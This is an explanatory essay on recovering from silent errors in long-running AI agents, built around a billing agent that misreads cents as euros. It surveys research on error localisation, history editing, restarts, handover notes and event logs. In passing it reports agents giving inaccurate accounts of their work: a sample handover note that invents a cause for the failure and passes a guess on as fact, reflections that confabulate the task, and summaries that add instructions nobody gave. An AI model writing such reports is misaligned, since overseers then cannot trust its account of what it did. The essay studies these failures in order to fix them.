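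Training also made the model worse at using good work. When the model was shown a correct draft, its accuracy on the AIME 2024 problems was 73.1% before training and 50.6% after, and it fell by similar amounts on the other three competitions. An agent with this weakness might redo the shop's customer matching as well as the currency conversion.

All these figures come from small sets of hard problems. The AIME 2024 set has 10 problems, and the largest competition set has 21. Attempting each problem 16 times reduces random variation, but ten problems may still be unrepresentative. The team also chose problems that strong open models solved only some of the time, so the drop would probably be smaller on an ordinary mix of problems.

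The drafts came from the three best open models on each task. GPT-OSS-20B was never one of them, so its losses in the main test came entirely from other models' mistakes. But its accuracy also fell when the team had it repeatedly revise its own solutions, while majority voting over independent attempts became more accurate.

### Wrong answers and wrong arguments

These results seem to conflict with the running-sum experiment, in which thinking models were just as accurate after a history of wrong totals as after a history of correct ones. This is probably because a wrong total is only a number, so the models could ignore it and add up the words again. The drafts in *Contextual Drag*, by contrast, are full written solutions, without the private reasoning behind them. They contain a method the model can follow, and the flaw may be a single step among many sound ones.

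This explanation is based on a comparison of two separate experiments, and neither team varied this factor on its own. It also can't fully account for the results, because bare wrong answers lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy in the repeated-question test by Nam and colleagues.

An agent's transcript usually resembles a draft more than a list of totals. By step 50, the context of the shop's agent contains a reason for believing the amounts are in euros, a script based on that belief, and a series of tool results indicating success.

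### The case for leaving errors in the context

*Context Engineering for AI Agents* (Ji, 2025), a set of lessons from building the agent Manus, recommends leaving failed actions in the context. Ji argues that erasing a failure removes evidence, and that a model becomes less likely to try something similar when the failed action and its error message stay in the context. Ji bases these claims on experience with the product and gives no measurements.

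Editing an early turn also raises costs, because the provider can't reuse its saved computation for anything after the edit. Ji reports that Claude Sonnet's input cost $0.30 per million tokens (word fragments) when saved and $3 when not, and that Manus read about 100 tokens for every one it wrote. A harness that edits the history at every step would therefore be expensive to run.

A single repair costs little. If editing step 8 forced the provider to reprocess 90,000 tokens, the extra charge at those prices would be about 24 cents. The saved computation may also have expired by the time a person notices the mistake.

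The better argument for appending a correction is that it keeps an accurate record of what happened, including the email to the accountant, and nobody has to decide which turns to keep. It also leaves the customer matches in place.

Ji's argument about learning from failure applies less well to undetected errors. A failed command produces an error message at once, whereas the shop's misreading is followed by forty steps that appear to succeed. Ji also warns that models imitate repeated patterns in their context, so leaving those forty steps in view may be risky. The documentation for Roo Code, another programming agent, advises against relying on a corrective message to fix a poisoned context. It says the message may suppress the symptoms for a while, but the error is likely to return once the conversation moves beyond what the correction covered. The documentation includes no measurements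 either.

### Appending compared with deleting

Gumaan (2026), in *Feedback That Backfires*, measured whether a record of a failed call makes a model less likely to repeat it. Let $C$ be the context before the attempt, $a$ the call that fails and $o$ the error message. With $\pi$ for the model's probabilities and $\oplus$ for adding to the context, the corrective gain is

$$G(a) = \log \pi(a \mid C) - \log \pi(a \mid C \oplus (a, o))$$

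$G$ was negative for all six models tested, although on Ji's account it should be positive. When Gumaan compared four candidate calls, the probability of the failed one rose from 0.06 before the attempt to 0.54 after it. Most of this increase came from having the text of the call in the context, whatever message followed it. An instruction not to repeat the call did not help.

Deleting the attempt led to even more repetition, because it put the model back in the situation that had produced the mistake. Replacing the exact call with a description of the failure removed 76% of the effect. These models had at most 1.7 billion parameters, far fewer than the models that run most agents have, so the figures may not apply to those larger models.

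Woo, Conde and Reviriego (2026), in *Same Error, Different Recovery*, tested 13 open models with 3 to 70 billion parameters. After a failed tool call, they either kept the call or deleted it, and in both cases added a new message explaining the failure and what to do next. Deleting the call lowered the share of correct next actions by 3.8 points in the smaller group of models and 1.9 points in the larger. Both differences were within the five-point margin the team had set for treating the two approaches as equivalent.

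The position of the explanation could matter much more. When the team deleted the call and attached the explanation to the user's original request, Llama 3.3 70B stopped after 2% of the errors it could not fix, compared with 95% when they left the conversation alone. When the team kept the call and put the explanation in a new message, it stopped every time. In recorded coding sessions, keeping the call clearly helped one of two models, raising its share of correct choices from 45.6% to 57.8%. Keeping the call did not save computation at that step, and the team did not measure whether it saved any later.

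Failed calls are visible to the agent, so neither experiment settles what to do about silent errors. The grid experiment by Pakhomov and colleagues comes closer, because the agents there had received confirmation of their wrong entries. Besides adding a note, the team tried rewriting the history so that the agent seemed to have entered the correct value, while the grid still held the wrong one. Recovery fell from 50% with the unedited history to 44%. Like the note, the rewritten history contained the right value, but it also implied that the cell needed no more work. The two methods aren't perfectly comparable, because the note came in a user's message and models may give more weight to those.

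Restoring the shop's database creates a related problem, because the transcript still shows 40,000 rows loaded. The same team tested such mismatches in AppWorld, the set of simulated apps. When a change was missing from the database, GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 completed 28% of tasks if the history showed the change as successful and 45% if it showed the change as failed. The owner should therefore tell the agent that the loaded rows are gone, as well as giving it the correct unit. The message should also list the script, the saved memory and the emailed estimate, so the owner must already know what the agent built on its mistake.

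## Finding and removing the faulty turns

A correction at the end of the conversation leaves the faulty reasoning in the context, where it can still affect the agent's later work. The harness can instead edit the history before it next sends the context to the model, changing only chosen turns. It can delete a turn, mask it (hide its content, usually behind a short placeholder) or replace it with other text, such as a summary or a corrected version. In the shop's case, it might remove step 8's conclusion that the amounts are in euros and keep the customer matches from steps 10 to 14.

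Someone must first notice that the run has failed, then find the turn where it went wrong, and then decide what to do with that turn. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) points out that even after someone detects a failure, finding the step that caused it in a long run is a hard research problem. The shop's owner noticed the inflated amounts at step 50, but nothing in the database linked them to step 8.

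### Locating the decisive error in a long run

Qi, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *TRAJDEBUG*, call a step decisive if correcting it would have turned the failure into a success, with earlier steps unchanged and later steps going well. The goal is to find the earliest such step, which is hard because failed runs contain many other mistakes. Annotators found 381 errors in 50 failed runs, an average of 7.6 per run. Of the errors other than the decisive one in each run, the agents later repaired 61.9%, 31.4% persisted to the end, and the rest were never repaired but did no harm. Someone who stops at the first mistake may therefore blame one that the agent later fixed.

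*LongRCA Bench* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) is the largest collection of long runs. It contains 1,140 failed runs with no planted errors, averaging 156 steps. The decisive error came a median of 48 steps before the end, close to the shop's delay of 42. In one case much like the shop's, a travel-planning agent mistook the nightly price of a room for the price of a two-night stay. A later check corrected the food and activity budget but not the lodging total.

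With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the best of five existing methods identified the exact step that introduced the error in 13.2% of these runs. The team's method summarises the log in segments to pick out suspicious steps, then retrieves their original text. It also retrieves earlier instructions to check whether a suspicious step introduced the error or only carried out a faulty order. This method identified the exact step in 24.1% of runs and came within five steps in 37.4%. On a sample of 200 runs, it identified the exact step in 30.0% with GPT-5.6 Sol and 31.5% with Kimi K3. Qi and colleagues found similar rates on coding runs of about 120 steps. Seven models asked directly were right 7% to 17% of the time, and the method Qi and colleagues developed was right 24.4% of the time.

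Finding the faulty step is hard partly because people disagree about it too. When two of Zhang and colleagues' annotators read the same run independently, they chose the same step 40.3% of the time, and 38.1% of pairs were more than 20 steps apart. Experts settled the final labels, but some of the methods' answers that were marked wrong may still be defensible.

Planted errors are much easier to find than natural ones. In *RecordRoute*, Duan, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a small program to compare the steps within a run by their words and fragments of words. It picked the exact step in 90.9% of runs with planted errors, but in only 27.1% and 37.5% of runs in two sets of natural failures. Length doesn't fully explain the gap, because runs in one of the natural sets average about nine steps, compared with about six for the planted ones. The program had far more planted examples to learn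 from, which probably explains part of the gap. It still found 86.8% of the planted errors when the team hid the content words, so planted errors may differ from their surroundings in form as well as meaning.

Duan and colleagues point out that natural errors are also hard to trace because later steps repeat them, so the same false claim appears in several places. *DeFA* (2026) reports that its method became less accurate without information about how errors pass between steps. How best to read the log is less clear. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025), an early benchmark, found that models located the faulty step more accurately when they read the log piece by piece, but on Zhang and colleagues' longer runs, reading it all at once was slightly more accurate (7.6% against 5.3%).

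For a person making the repair, a short list may be more useful than a single guess. On the natural failures, Duan and colleagues' program picked the labelled step 37.5% of the time, but its top three guesses included that step 77.8% of the time. The shop's owner also knows that the amounts are exactly 100 times too large, a clue that these benchmarks don't provide. Searching the run for a factor of 100 leads to the script, and the agent's reasons for writing it lead back to the column.

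Even a rough diagnosis can help. Qi and colleagues reran failed tasks with a diagnosis added to the agent's instructions. Diagnoses from the more accurate method raised average success from 78.1% to 88.9%. Asking a model what went wrong and using its answer as the diagnosis raised it to 87.3%, only 1.6 points less. The comparison doesn't include reruns without feedback, so some of the gain may come from the second try.

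### Loci: scoring each update and deciding what to do

*Where Did We Go Wrong?* (Morosini, Sun and Perakis, 2026) combines locating and deciding in a method called Loci. The method applies to a narrower problem, in which an assistant works out which item on a known list a user wants. Each exchange produces an update, a constraint that rules out some items. If the user asks for a flight "not before 6 p.m." and the assistant records "before 6 p.m.", that update rules out the right flight, and every later proposal will be wrong. When the user rejects a proposal, the assistant learns that something is wrong but not which update caused the error.

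Loci considers each remaining candidate in turn. If that candidate were the right one, every update that excludes it would have to be wrong, so a candidate is more plausible if it requires fewer wrong updates. Let $\rho$ be the reliability, meaning the assumed chance that an update is right. Let $\kappa$ be the error weight, which reflects how likely a mistaken update would be to take the form the assistant recorded. Candidate $x$ then gets this weight from update $i$:

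$$L_i(x) = \begin{cases} \rho & \text{if update } i \text{ allows } x \\ (1-\rho)\,\kappa & \text{if update } i \text{ excludes } x \end{cases}$$

The belief in a candidate, $b(x)$, is its prior probability $p_0(x)$ multiplied by its weights from all the updates, then scaled so that the beliefs in all candidates except the rejected one add up to 1:

$$b(x) = \frac{p_0(x)\prod_i L_i(x)}{\sum_{x'} p_0(x')\prod_i L_i(x')}$$

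The corruption score of an update is the total belief in the candidates it excludes, which is the probability that the update is wrong:

$$c_i = \sum_{x \text{ excluded by } i} b(x)$$

Suppose there are four candidates, A to D, and the user has rejected A. Update 1 excludes B, update 2 excludes B and C, and update 3 excludes D. With equal priors, a reliability of 0.9 and an error weight of 0.5, each update contributes 0.9 to a candidate it allows and 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05 to one it excludes.

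| Candidate | Updates that must be wrong | Product of weights | Belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | 1 and 2 | 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.9 = 0.00225 | 0.03 |
| C | 2 | 0.9 × 0.05 × 0.9 = 0.0405 | 0.49 |
| D | 3 | 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.0405 | 0.49 |

Update 1 excludes only B, so its score is 0.03. Update 2 excludes B and C and scores 0.51, and update 3 excludes D and scores 0.49. The scores add up to slightly more than 1 because more than one update may be wrong.

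Loci then compares the highest score with two thresholds. If the score is below the lower one, the assistant keeps all its updates and carries on. If it is at or above the upper one, Loci masks the highest-scoring update, so the assistant stops applying it. If the score falls in between, the assistant asks the user to verify the update. The process then repeats with the remaining updates. The team chose the thresholds that led to the fewest further exchanges in tests on other conversations.

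In the example, the assistant should verify update 2 before removing it if 0.51 is at or above the lower threshold and below the upper one. Masking it immediately would discard a correct update almost half the time. If the user confirms update 2, B and C are ruled out, so the answer is D and update 3 is wrong. If the user says update 2 is wrong, C is 18 times as likely as B.

Morosini and colleagues tested Loci on a version of Twenty Questions with 21 to 37 possible answers, replacing some updates with wrong ones. At the highest error rate, where failed games contained 2.7 wrong updates on average, Loci ranked a wrong update first in 74.4% of failed games. The best alternative did so in 62.8%. For each update, it counts the possible answers that would fit if only that update were wrong. With a single planted error, this counting method did slightly better than Loci (73.7% against 71.9%),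 so Loci's advantage is mainly in games with several errors.

In a second test, Llama 3.1 8B wrote its own questions and made its own mistakes. The team counted the further questions, checks and wrong guesses after the first failure. Loci needed 46% to 79% fewer than the best alternative, depending on the subject. Some of this reduction came from masking, which adds nothing to the count, while most of the alternatives had to verify every suspect. When Loci also had to verify every suspect, the reduction was 35% to 50%. Under the same rule, asking Llama to find its own mistakes took 21.2 exchanges on average, against 12.5 for Loci. The team suggests that whatever made the model misread an answer also affected its diagnosis.

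These results depend on the strong assumptions that the list of candidates is finite and contains the right answer, and that verification is always accurate. A user who confirms a wrong update by mistake would cause the agent to keep the error. The question of whether the shop's column is in euros or cents would fit these assumptions, since there are only two candidates and the owner knows the answer. But most of an agent's steps run commands or write code rather than rule out items on a list.

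Verifying isn't always worthwhile, even when it is reliable. In a test on hotel, restaurant and attraction searches, masking every suspect turn took 2.13 exchanges on average, compared with 2.63 for the policy with thresholds. This is probably because the assistant could easily ask again for anything it had discarded. Similarly, the shop's agent can discard its conclusion about the column, because looking at the column again takes one query. The customer matches took five steps, so it makes more sense to check a sample of them before deciding whether to discard them.

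### Removing the model's own turns

Removing the wrong turn may do nothing or cause harm. In *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) took 237 conversations in which a model had done worse when a task arrived in pieces than in a single message. They replaced one of the model's replies with "Acknowledged", resent the user's later messages and had the model answer them again. On average, 31.5% of the edits in a conversation improved the final result, 57.6% did not change it and 10.8% made it worse. The edited turn's distance from the end made almost no difference, so a simple rule such as removing the oldest turns would not find the harmful ones.

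The team also replaced all the model's earlier replies at once and had it rewrite only the last reply. On tasks graded only as right or wrong, this turned 50.9% of failed conversations into successes and 14.7% of successful ones into failures. A repair begins only after someone has noticed a failure, so the first figure is more relevant here. It may overstate the benefit, because some of the failed conversations might have succeeded on a second try anyway. Scores rose by 22 points on tasks that required the model to write function calls, but fell by 13 points on programming tasks, which are closer to much of what agents do.

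Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, asked whether models need their own past replies in ordinary conversations. They took 350 real conversations of five to ten rounds and had GPT-5.2 and three smaller open models (GPT-OSS-20B, Qwen3-4B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B) answer the users' messages with different amounts of history. GPT-5 then compared each answer with one written from the full history. The table counts the models whose answers were about as good as the full-history answers, or better.

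| What the model saw besides the current message | Models with comparable quality |
|---|---|
| All user messages, and a one-sentence summary of each reply | 3 of 4 |
| The previous exchange only | 3 of 4 |
| All user messages, with a placeholder for each reply | 1 of 4 |
| Nothing | 0 of 4 |

Using summaries or only the previous exchange cut the context to about an eighth of its length, partly because 36.4% of the users' later messages were requests that needed no history. Omitting the assistant's earlier replies hurt most when the user was following up on one of them. If a user objects to the second reference in a list, for example, the model needs the list in its context. On follow-up messages, answers written without the earlier replies won only about 40% of comparisons for Qwen3-4B and 30% for GPT-5.2.

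Most steps in an agent's run are follow-ups that use earlier results, so these savings may not apply there. The sliding window in the running-sum experiment had the same limit. Summarising step 8, like compaction, could also preserve the error while dropping the evidence against it.

A study by Huang and colleagues supports removing a turn known to be faulty. In 104 of 729 replies, GPT-5.2 had carried over something harmful from an earlier reply, such as an invented fact or a setting from a different piece of code. For the 96 cases in the three most common categories, the researchers replaced the earlier replies with unrelated text of the same length and generated new answers. The problem disappeared in all 96, so it probably came from the content of the earlier replies and not the length of the conversation.

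### Deleting step 8 and leaving the rest

Suppose the owner correctly traces the shop's error to step 8 and deletes only that step. The script, the emailed estimate and the line in the plan all remain. When the agent rereads its plan, it finds an unqualified statement about the unit. Before the deletion, it could have looked back and seen that it had inferred the unit from a column of whole numbers. Now it can't tell whether it inferred the unit or the owner supplied it.

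In the experiment by Li and colleagues, the model rewrote every reply after the edited one, so any consequences of the removed turn could disappear with it. The experiment therefore doesn't show how an agent would handle a history in which steps 9 to 50 remain as they were and the agent has already acted on them.

The edit therefore has to cover the consequences as well as the source:

| Turn | Edit | Reason |
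|---|---|---|
| Step 8, the rows the agent read | Keep | The figures are accurate, and the agent may need to check them again |
| Step 8, the conclusion | Replace with the correct unit | It is the source of the error |
| Step 9, the line in the plan | Replace, in the saved plan too | The agent would otherwise read it back |
| Steps 10 to 14, customer matches | Keep, and check a sample | They didn't depend on the unit |
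| Steps 15 to 30, the script and the loading | Replace with a note that the load was wrong and the owner has undone it | The script is faulty and the rows no longer exist |
| Step 33, the saved memory and skill | Mask here, and withdraw both from long-term memory | A later session could load them |
| Step 41, the email | Keep, marked as wrong | The accountant still has it |

Unlike the rewritten histories in Pakhomov and colleagues' grid experiment, the notes must match the real state of the shop's systems. If the harness only changed "multiplied by 100" to "loaded unchanged", the agent would treat the orders as already loaded correctly, even though the database contained none of them.

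This table was easy to make because the example states what depended on the unit. In a real run, someone would have to work that out for every step, unless the agent had recorded which facts each conclusion relied on. Discarding everything after step 8 would avoid the sorting, but it would also discard the sound work.

### Practical limits on editing

Harnesses already edit histories, mainly to save space. Huang and colleagues note that Claude Code, Codex and Cursor clear or compress old tool outputs and reasoning. When there is an undetected error, this can remove accurate information and leave the error in place. For example, clearing the output of step 8 would delete the accurate row containing 1999 but keep the agent's conclusion about it.

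An edited history must also be in a format that the model's interface accepts. User and assistant turns normally alternate in conversations, so Huang and colleagues replaced each reply with a placeholder and told the model what the placeholder meant. Many interfaces link a tool call to its result with an identifier, and an interface may reject a history that contains only one of them. The harness should therefore keep both or remove both, though it can shorten the text of the result.

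Replacement text can also mislead the model about what it did. When Huang and colleagues filled past replies with unrelated text, GPT-5.2 apologised in one answer for writing "unrelated garbage text". If the harness rewrites step 8 in the agent's voice to say that it checked the column and found cents, the agent may rely on a check that never happened. Giving the correct unit in a message clearly from the owner is safer.

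A model's reasoning before it acts can be harder to edit than its visible turns. Some providers return this reasoning in signed or encrypted blocks, which the harness sends back so that the model can continue a task across several tool calls. The harness can't correct a single sentence inside such a block. If the block contains the agent's false conclusion that the amounts were in euros, the harness must remove the whole block, where the interface allows it. Otherwise, the false conclusion stays in the context even after the harness has corrected every visible turn.

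## Starting again with a fresh context and choosing what to carry over

In a restart, the harness closes the old conversation and gives the model the task again in a new one, with or without notes from the failed attempt. Unlike editing the history, this doesn't require judging every turn, and it also discards any reasoning in encrypted blocks, which nobody can edit.

A restart differs from a rewind, which keeps the history up to a chosen point. If the harness rewound the shop's agent to step 7, its context would still contain the first seven steps. A restart also differs from compaction, in which the model summarises the whole history, including the faulty part.

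A restart clears only the context. IBM's Bob, for example, keeps its rules and project files on disk when a user opens a new task. If the shop's agent saved "amounts are in euros" in a plan file or long-term memory, the new session may load that note again.

### Why coding tools recommend a new session

IBM calls starting a new task the reliable fix for a poisoned context, and Roo Code's documentation advises users to treat a compromised session as disposable. Both recommendations are based on how the tools resend the conversation, not on measurements.

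Anthropic has described using restarts for a different problem, Claude Sonnet 4.5's tendency to finish work prematurely as its context filled up. Compaction did not fix this, so Anthropic's harness cleared the context and started a fresh agent with a structured handover. Claude Opus 4.5 largely lacked this tendency, so Anthropic dropped the restarts. This case supports the view that a restart can remove influences that compaction leaves in place, but it involved no false beliefs.

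### Models that get lost in conversation

Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) provide better evidence in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*. They split each of 600 instructions into pieces, drawing on six kinds of task, including programming, database queries and school mathematics. A simulated user then gave each of 15 models at most one piece per turn. For example, one problem is to work out how long a boy needs to make 60 snowballs. In the split version, the user first asks only how long he needs, and later messages add his target, his speed and the rate at which the snowballs melt.

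The models scored 39% lower on average when the instruction was split across messages than when they received the original in one message. Splitting had also changed the wording, so the team put all the pieces into a single fresh prompt as a list. Models then kept 95.1% of their original score, which rules out the wording as the main cause. The models often answered too early, filled the gaps with assumptions, and relied on those answers later. The shop's agent similarly guessed the currency unit from a column of whole numbers.

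On four of the tasks, the team also tested restating the user's information within the old conversation. The table gives average scores out of 100.

| How the model received the information | GPT-4o mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Original instruction in one message | 86.8 | 93.0 |
| All pieces in one fresh prompt | 84.4 | 90.9 |
| One piece per turn | 50.4 | 59.1 |
| One piece per turn, each message repeating the earlier pieces | 61.8 | 65.3 |
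| One piece per turn, then a final message restating them all | 66.5 | 76.6 |

The final restatement recovered about half of the performance the models had lost relative to a fresh prompt containing the same information. The comparison favours the old conversation, because the models had several tries and a correct answer at any turn counted as a success. This is good evidence that a model's earlier replies can hold it back even after it has all the information it needs.

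The result doesn't transfer directly to agents. In these tasks the user's messages contained all the necessary information, whereas an agent gets much of its information from tool results, so a list of the owner's instructions would not include the customer matches.

Newer studies still find a drop, though on other tasks. In *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?*, Handa and Azad (2026) split factual questions across messages for ten models, including GPT-5.6 Luna. Scores fell by 17% without document search and by 11.7% with searches that used all the user's messages so far. Repeating earlier messages nearly closed the gap for some search methods, so a fresh context is not always necessary. *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (2026) found that accuracy fell by up to about 30% when users changed their requests partway through. Huang and colleagues repeated the split mathematics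 problems and found that hiding the model's earlier replies restored part of the lost accuracy. None of these studies repeats the original six tasks on the leading models of late 2026, so the size of the effect on those models is uncertain.

### ERGO: restarting when the model becomes unsure

Khalid, Jeyaganthan and colleagues (2025), in *ERGO*, automated the restart. Before a model produces each token, it assigns a probability $P_i(v)$ to every token $v$ in its vocabulary. The entropy of these probabilities measures how undecided the model is at position $i$:

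$$H_i = -\sum_v P_i(v)\log P_i(v)$$

With natural logarithms, entropy is 0.69 if the model is evenly split between two tokens and 0.06 if it gives one of them 99%. ERGO averages the entropy over each reply. When the average rises from one turn to the next by more than a set threshold, three things happen:

1. The model receives only the user's messages so far and rewrites them as a single prompt.
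2. A fresh instance of the model answers that prompt.
3. The conversation continues from the new prompt and answer, without the earlier replies.

On five of the six tasks from the earlier study, ERGO raised GPT-4o's average score from 51.4 to 75.6, close to the 79.2 the model scored when it received all the pieces in one message. GPT-4o mini's average rose from 44.3 to 71.8, compared with 73.8 when it received everything in one message.

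The timing of the restarts seems to matter. When Llama 3.1 8B wrote function calls, ERGO gained 12.5 points, compared with 8.5 for restarts at fixed intervals and 4.5 for restarts at random. It also used fewer restarts than either. On database queries, ERGO gained 40 points, compared with 26.1 for fixed intervals, but it restarted more than twice as often, so better timing may not explain that difference.

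ERGO's trigger would be unreliable for silent errors, because a model can misread a column with full confidence. Its rewriting method is more useful here, because the model that writes the new prompt isn't given the old replies and so can't copy their mistakes. Laban and colleagues suggest a simpler method for users, asking the model in the old conversation to consolidate everything they have told it and then taking the result to a new conversation. However, that model still has its own mistakes in its context when it writes.

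Khalid and colleagues acknowledge that restarting without the model's replies may discard facts or reasoning that only those replies contained.

### The dilemma of the handover note

A restarted agent with no notes may repeat the mistake. The shop's new agent would be the same model reading the same column of whole numbers, and could again mistake them for euros. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) warns that a new session without a record of rejected approaches will propose them again. But if the old agent writes the notes, it may put its error into them.

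Notes save work in ordinary handovers. KC and Budathoki (2026), in *Handoff Debt*, interrupted a Qwen agent at 181 points across 75 programming tasks and let another agent continue from the same files. When the second agent was also Qwen, it needed a median of 99 recorded events (actions and tool results) without notes and 53 with a written summary. It solved 46.4% of the tasks without notes and 51.4% with the summary, a difference that was not statistically significant. Its instructions were to treat the notes as historical evidence and check them. The study did not separate out cases in which the first agent held a false belief, so it is better evidence of the benefit of notes than of their danger.

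Dixit, Kamal and Oates (2026), in *Honest Lying*, examined the danger in Reflexion, a method in which an agent writes a reflection on each failed attempt and reads it before trying the same task again, with the same description. In old logs of GPT-3.5 Turbo doing household chores in the text game ALFWorld, they found 16 tasks in which the agent kept writing nearly the same reflection. None of the 121 reflections on those tasks named the object the task was about. One task was to cool a mug and put it in a coffee machine, but all 14 reflections on it were about a tomato and a microwave.

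The team calls this memory confabulation. The agent stores a false account of the task or the failure and keeps acting on it, even though it is given the correct description at every attempt.

To see whether the reflections did harm, the team ran the 16 tasks again with no memory. Two tasks that had taken 7 and 8 attempts now took one each. The agent failed the other 14 in all ten attempts, which the team attributes to their difficulty. However, the paper is inconsistent about how the agent did with its original memories. According to the text, it solved none of the 16 tasks within ten attempts, but a table lists between 2 and 14 attempts to solve each. If the table is right, the agent solved ten tasks with bad reflections that it could not solve without any. The experiment shows that a false reflection can slow an agent down, but not that having no reflections is generally better.

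Dixit and colleagues then replaced the open-ended diagnosis with evidence from the run. A small program listed each action that had produced the response "Nothing happens" and each action the agent had repeated in a loop. The model received this list with the task description and an instruction not to invent its own interpretation. It now named the correct object in 134 of 156 reflections (86%). Some of this gain may come from repeating the task description, which names the object. The agent solved 3 of the 16 tasks. GPT-4o mini named the correct object in all 142 of its ordinary reflections and solved only 2, so an accurate note didn't make up for a lack of ability.

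The shop's run contains no failed action for such a program to find. The equivalent evidence would be the original row containing 1999, the totals that were 100 times too large, and the owner's statement of the correct unit.

### Errors carried through compaction

A compaction summary is also a handover note, and the model writes it with the whole contaminated history still in its context. If the summary omits the observations behind a conclusion, the agent can't reinterpret them when a later test contradicts that conclusion. *Semantic Context Handoff with On-Demand Evidence for Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) illustrates this problem with a debugging agent.

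In *CompAct-Bench*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested 12 recent models as summarisers. They chose 200 tasks that an agent had solved in all three runs, stopped a successful run partway, and had a model shorten the history to about a tenth of its length. The agent then continued from the summary, with no more actions than the successful run had needed. It completed 56.7% of the tasks on average, and 68.5% with summaries by Claude Opus 5, the best of the 12 models.

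Missing details and the tight limit on actions explain part of this loss. But summaries also presented open hypotheses as settled in 57% of the failed runs that ended early and 46% of those that ran out of actions.

Summaries can also add instructions that nobody gave. Min and Chen (2026), in *Prune the Summary, Not the History*, traced 35 failed runs in AppWorld, the set of simulated apps, and found that in 29 of them the failing action followed a specific entry in a summary. Tool outputs supported 4 of those entries and contradicted 3. The other 22 had no support. In one run, a user wanted to send a friend the film titles the friend had asked for. The summary shortened this to sending "the comma-separated movie list", and the agent sent every title it had.

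Min and Chen's remedy is a filter that removes each entry with no source in a tool output or the previous summary. With GPT-5.6 Luna, the share of AppWorld tasks solved in all three runs rose from 64.3% to 73.2%. The filter checks where an entry came from, not whether it is true, and entries with a source were correct about as often as those without one (92.2% versus 90.6%).

The line "Amounts are in euros" could pass this filter. If the agent had saved the line in its plan and read the plan back through a tool, the tool output would count as the line's source. Once a summary included the line, that summary would count as a source for it in the next one.

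Both studies mainly concern errors that summarising introduced. Neither planted a false belief in the history and counted how often it survived, so the survival rate for an error like the shop's is unknown.

### A bad and a good note for the billing example

Suppose the owner tells the old agent only that the billing totals were wrong and that the database is now back to its earlier state, then asks for a handover note. The agent might write this:

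> The first import failed because the billing database was corrupted. The owner has restored it. The old system stores amounts in euros and the new one needs cents, so run the saved conversion script again. Customer matching is complete and correct. Next, reload the 40,000 orders and send the accountant the month-end total.

The agent has invented a cause, much as the ALFWorld agent did, and passed on its guess about the unit as a fact. A new agent that followed this note would inflate the amounts again and wouldn't know that the accountant already has a false figure.

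A better note separates what somebody observed from what the new agent should recheck, and lists what has already happened outside the conversation:

> **Observations**
> - The "amount" column in the old system holds whole numbers. One order has the amount 1999 and a receipt for €19.99.
> - The owner has restored the billing database, which contains none of the old orders.
> - A file contains the previous agent's customer matches.
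>
> **Conclusions to recheck**
> - The old amounts are in cents. Compare ten more orders with their receipts.
> - The new system also expects cents. Check its documentation before loading anything.
> - The customer matches are correct. Check 50 at random.
>
> **Actions already taken**
> - The previous agent loaded the orders with amounts 100 times too large. The owner has removed them.
> - The previous agent emailed the accountant an estimate of €240,000 in unpaid orders. The correct figure should be about €2,400. Recalculate it and send a correction, because nobody has done so yet.

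The note leaves out the old argument for euros and the text of the script, since either could lead the new agent to repeat the mistake. None of the experiments described here tested this three-part layout on silent errors.

The owner could write the note, or the harness could fill in parts of it. KC and Budathoki's structured notes took the changed files and the latest test command from logs. The owner should also withdraw the saved memory and the conversion script before opening the new session. The handbook suggests testing the result by asking the new session to name the completed work, the open issues and the next check. Anything it can't name points to a gap in the note.

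### When a restart costs too much

The shop can restart with little rework because only seven steps came before the error and the customer matches are in a file. If the error had come at step 480, a full restart would mean redoing 479 steps. Even if someone had confirmed that the original steps were sound, an agent with a 1% chance of error at each step would have less than a 1% chance of repeating them all without a mistake. Returning to a checkpoint would keep the original steps.

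A restarted agent does much better when it keeps the files that are still sound. In Chen and colleagues' programming tasks, agents that took over a run at the three-quarter point, with its files but no history, solved 71.9% of them. Agents that began again from the original files, with the same number of actions left, solved 15.6%. Adding a summary to the existing files raised the success rate to 86.1%. At the one-quarter point, agents did about as well without a summary (66.7%) as with one (64.0%), so a summary may add little when the error is found early.

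Research tasks leave less behind in files, because the agent's findings are mostly in its conversation. In Chen and colleagues' search tasks, the success rate was 52.9% when compaction happened a quarter of the way through and 34.6% when it happened at three quarters. A restart without notes would lose any findings that were only in the conversation. Some observations are slow or expensive to repeat, such as a long test or an answer from a busy expert, and a price at a particular moment may be impossible to get again. In these cases, the old agent's raw results are worth saving with their source and time, even if its conclusions are not.

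Actions that the agent can't safely repeat need the most care. A new agent with no record of a payment may pay again. If nobody can list everything the old agent sent or paid for, the new agent should check the outbox and the payment accounts before it acts.

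## Keeping agent state as a versioned log of events

A harness can return an agent to step 7 only if it can still produce the agent's state at step 7. Many programs overwrite their state as they run, so only the latest version exists. In event sourcing, an established technique in business software, the program appends a record of each change to a log and computes its current state from that log. An agent's events include user messages, model replies, tool results and memory writes.

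Let $S_0$ be the starting state, $e_1, \dots, e_n$ the events in order, and $f$ the function that applies one event to a state, so that $S_i = f(S_{i-1}, e_i)$. Applying $f$ to every event in turn is called a fold:

$$S_n = \text{fold}(f, S_0, e_1, \dots, e_n)$$

The log is the list of events. A projection is anything the harness computes from it, such as the agent's current plan or the text it will send to the model next. A snapshot is a saved copy of a projection at one step, so the harness doesn't have to start from $e_1$ every time. The harness can recompute a lost snapshot, but not a lost event.

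To rewind to step $k$, the harness runs the same fold over only the first $k$ events. To branch, it starts a second log with those $k$ events and adds new ones. Rewinding the shop's agent to step 7 would give it a context without the misread column or anything that followed from it, and the log would still contain all 50 steps.

### Four designs

OpenHands, an open-source programming agent, keeps such a log. *The OpenHands Software Agent SDK* (Wang, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2026) describes a harness that saves every message, tool call and result as a separate file and never edits those files. The harness also records compaction as an event, by appending a summary and a list of the events the summary replaces. It applies this record whenever it builds the model's input, but the original events stay in the log. If compaction had removed the rows that the shop's agent read at step 8, a person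 could still find the value 1999 in the log.

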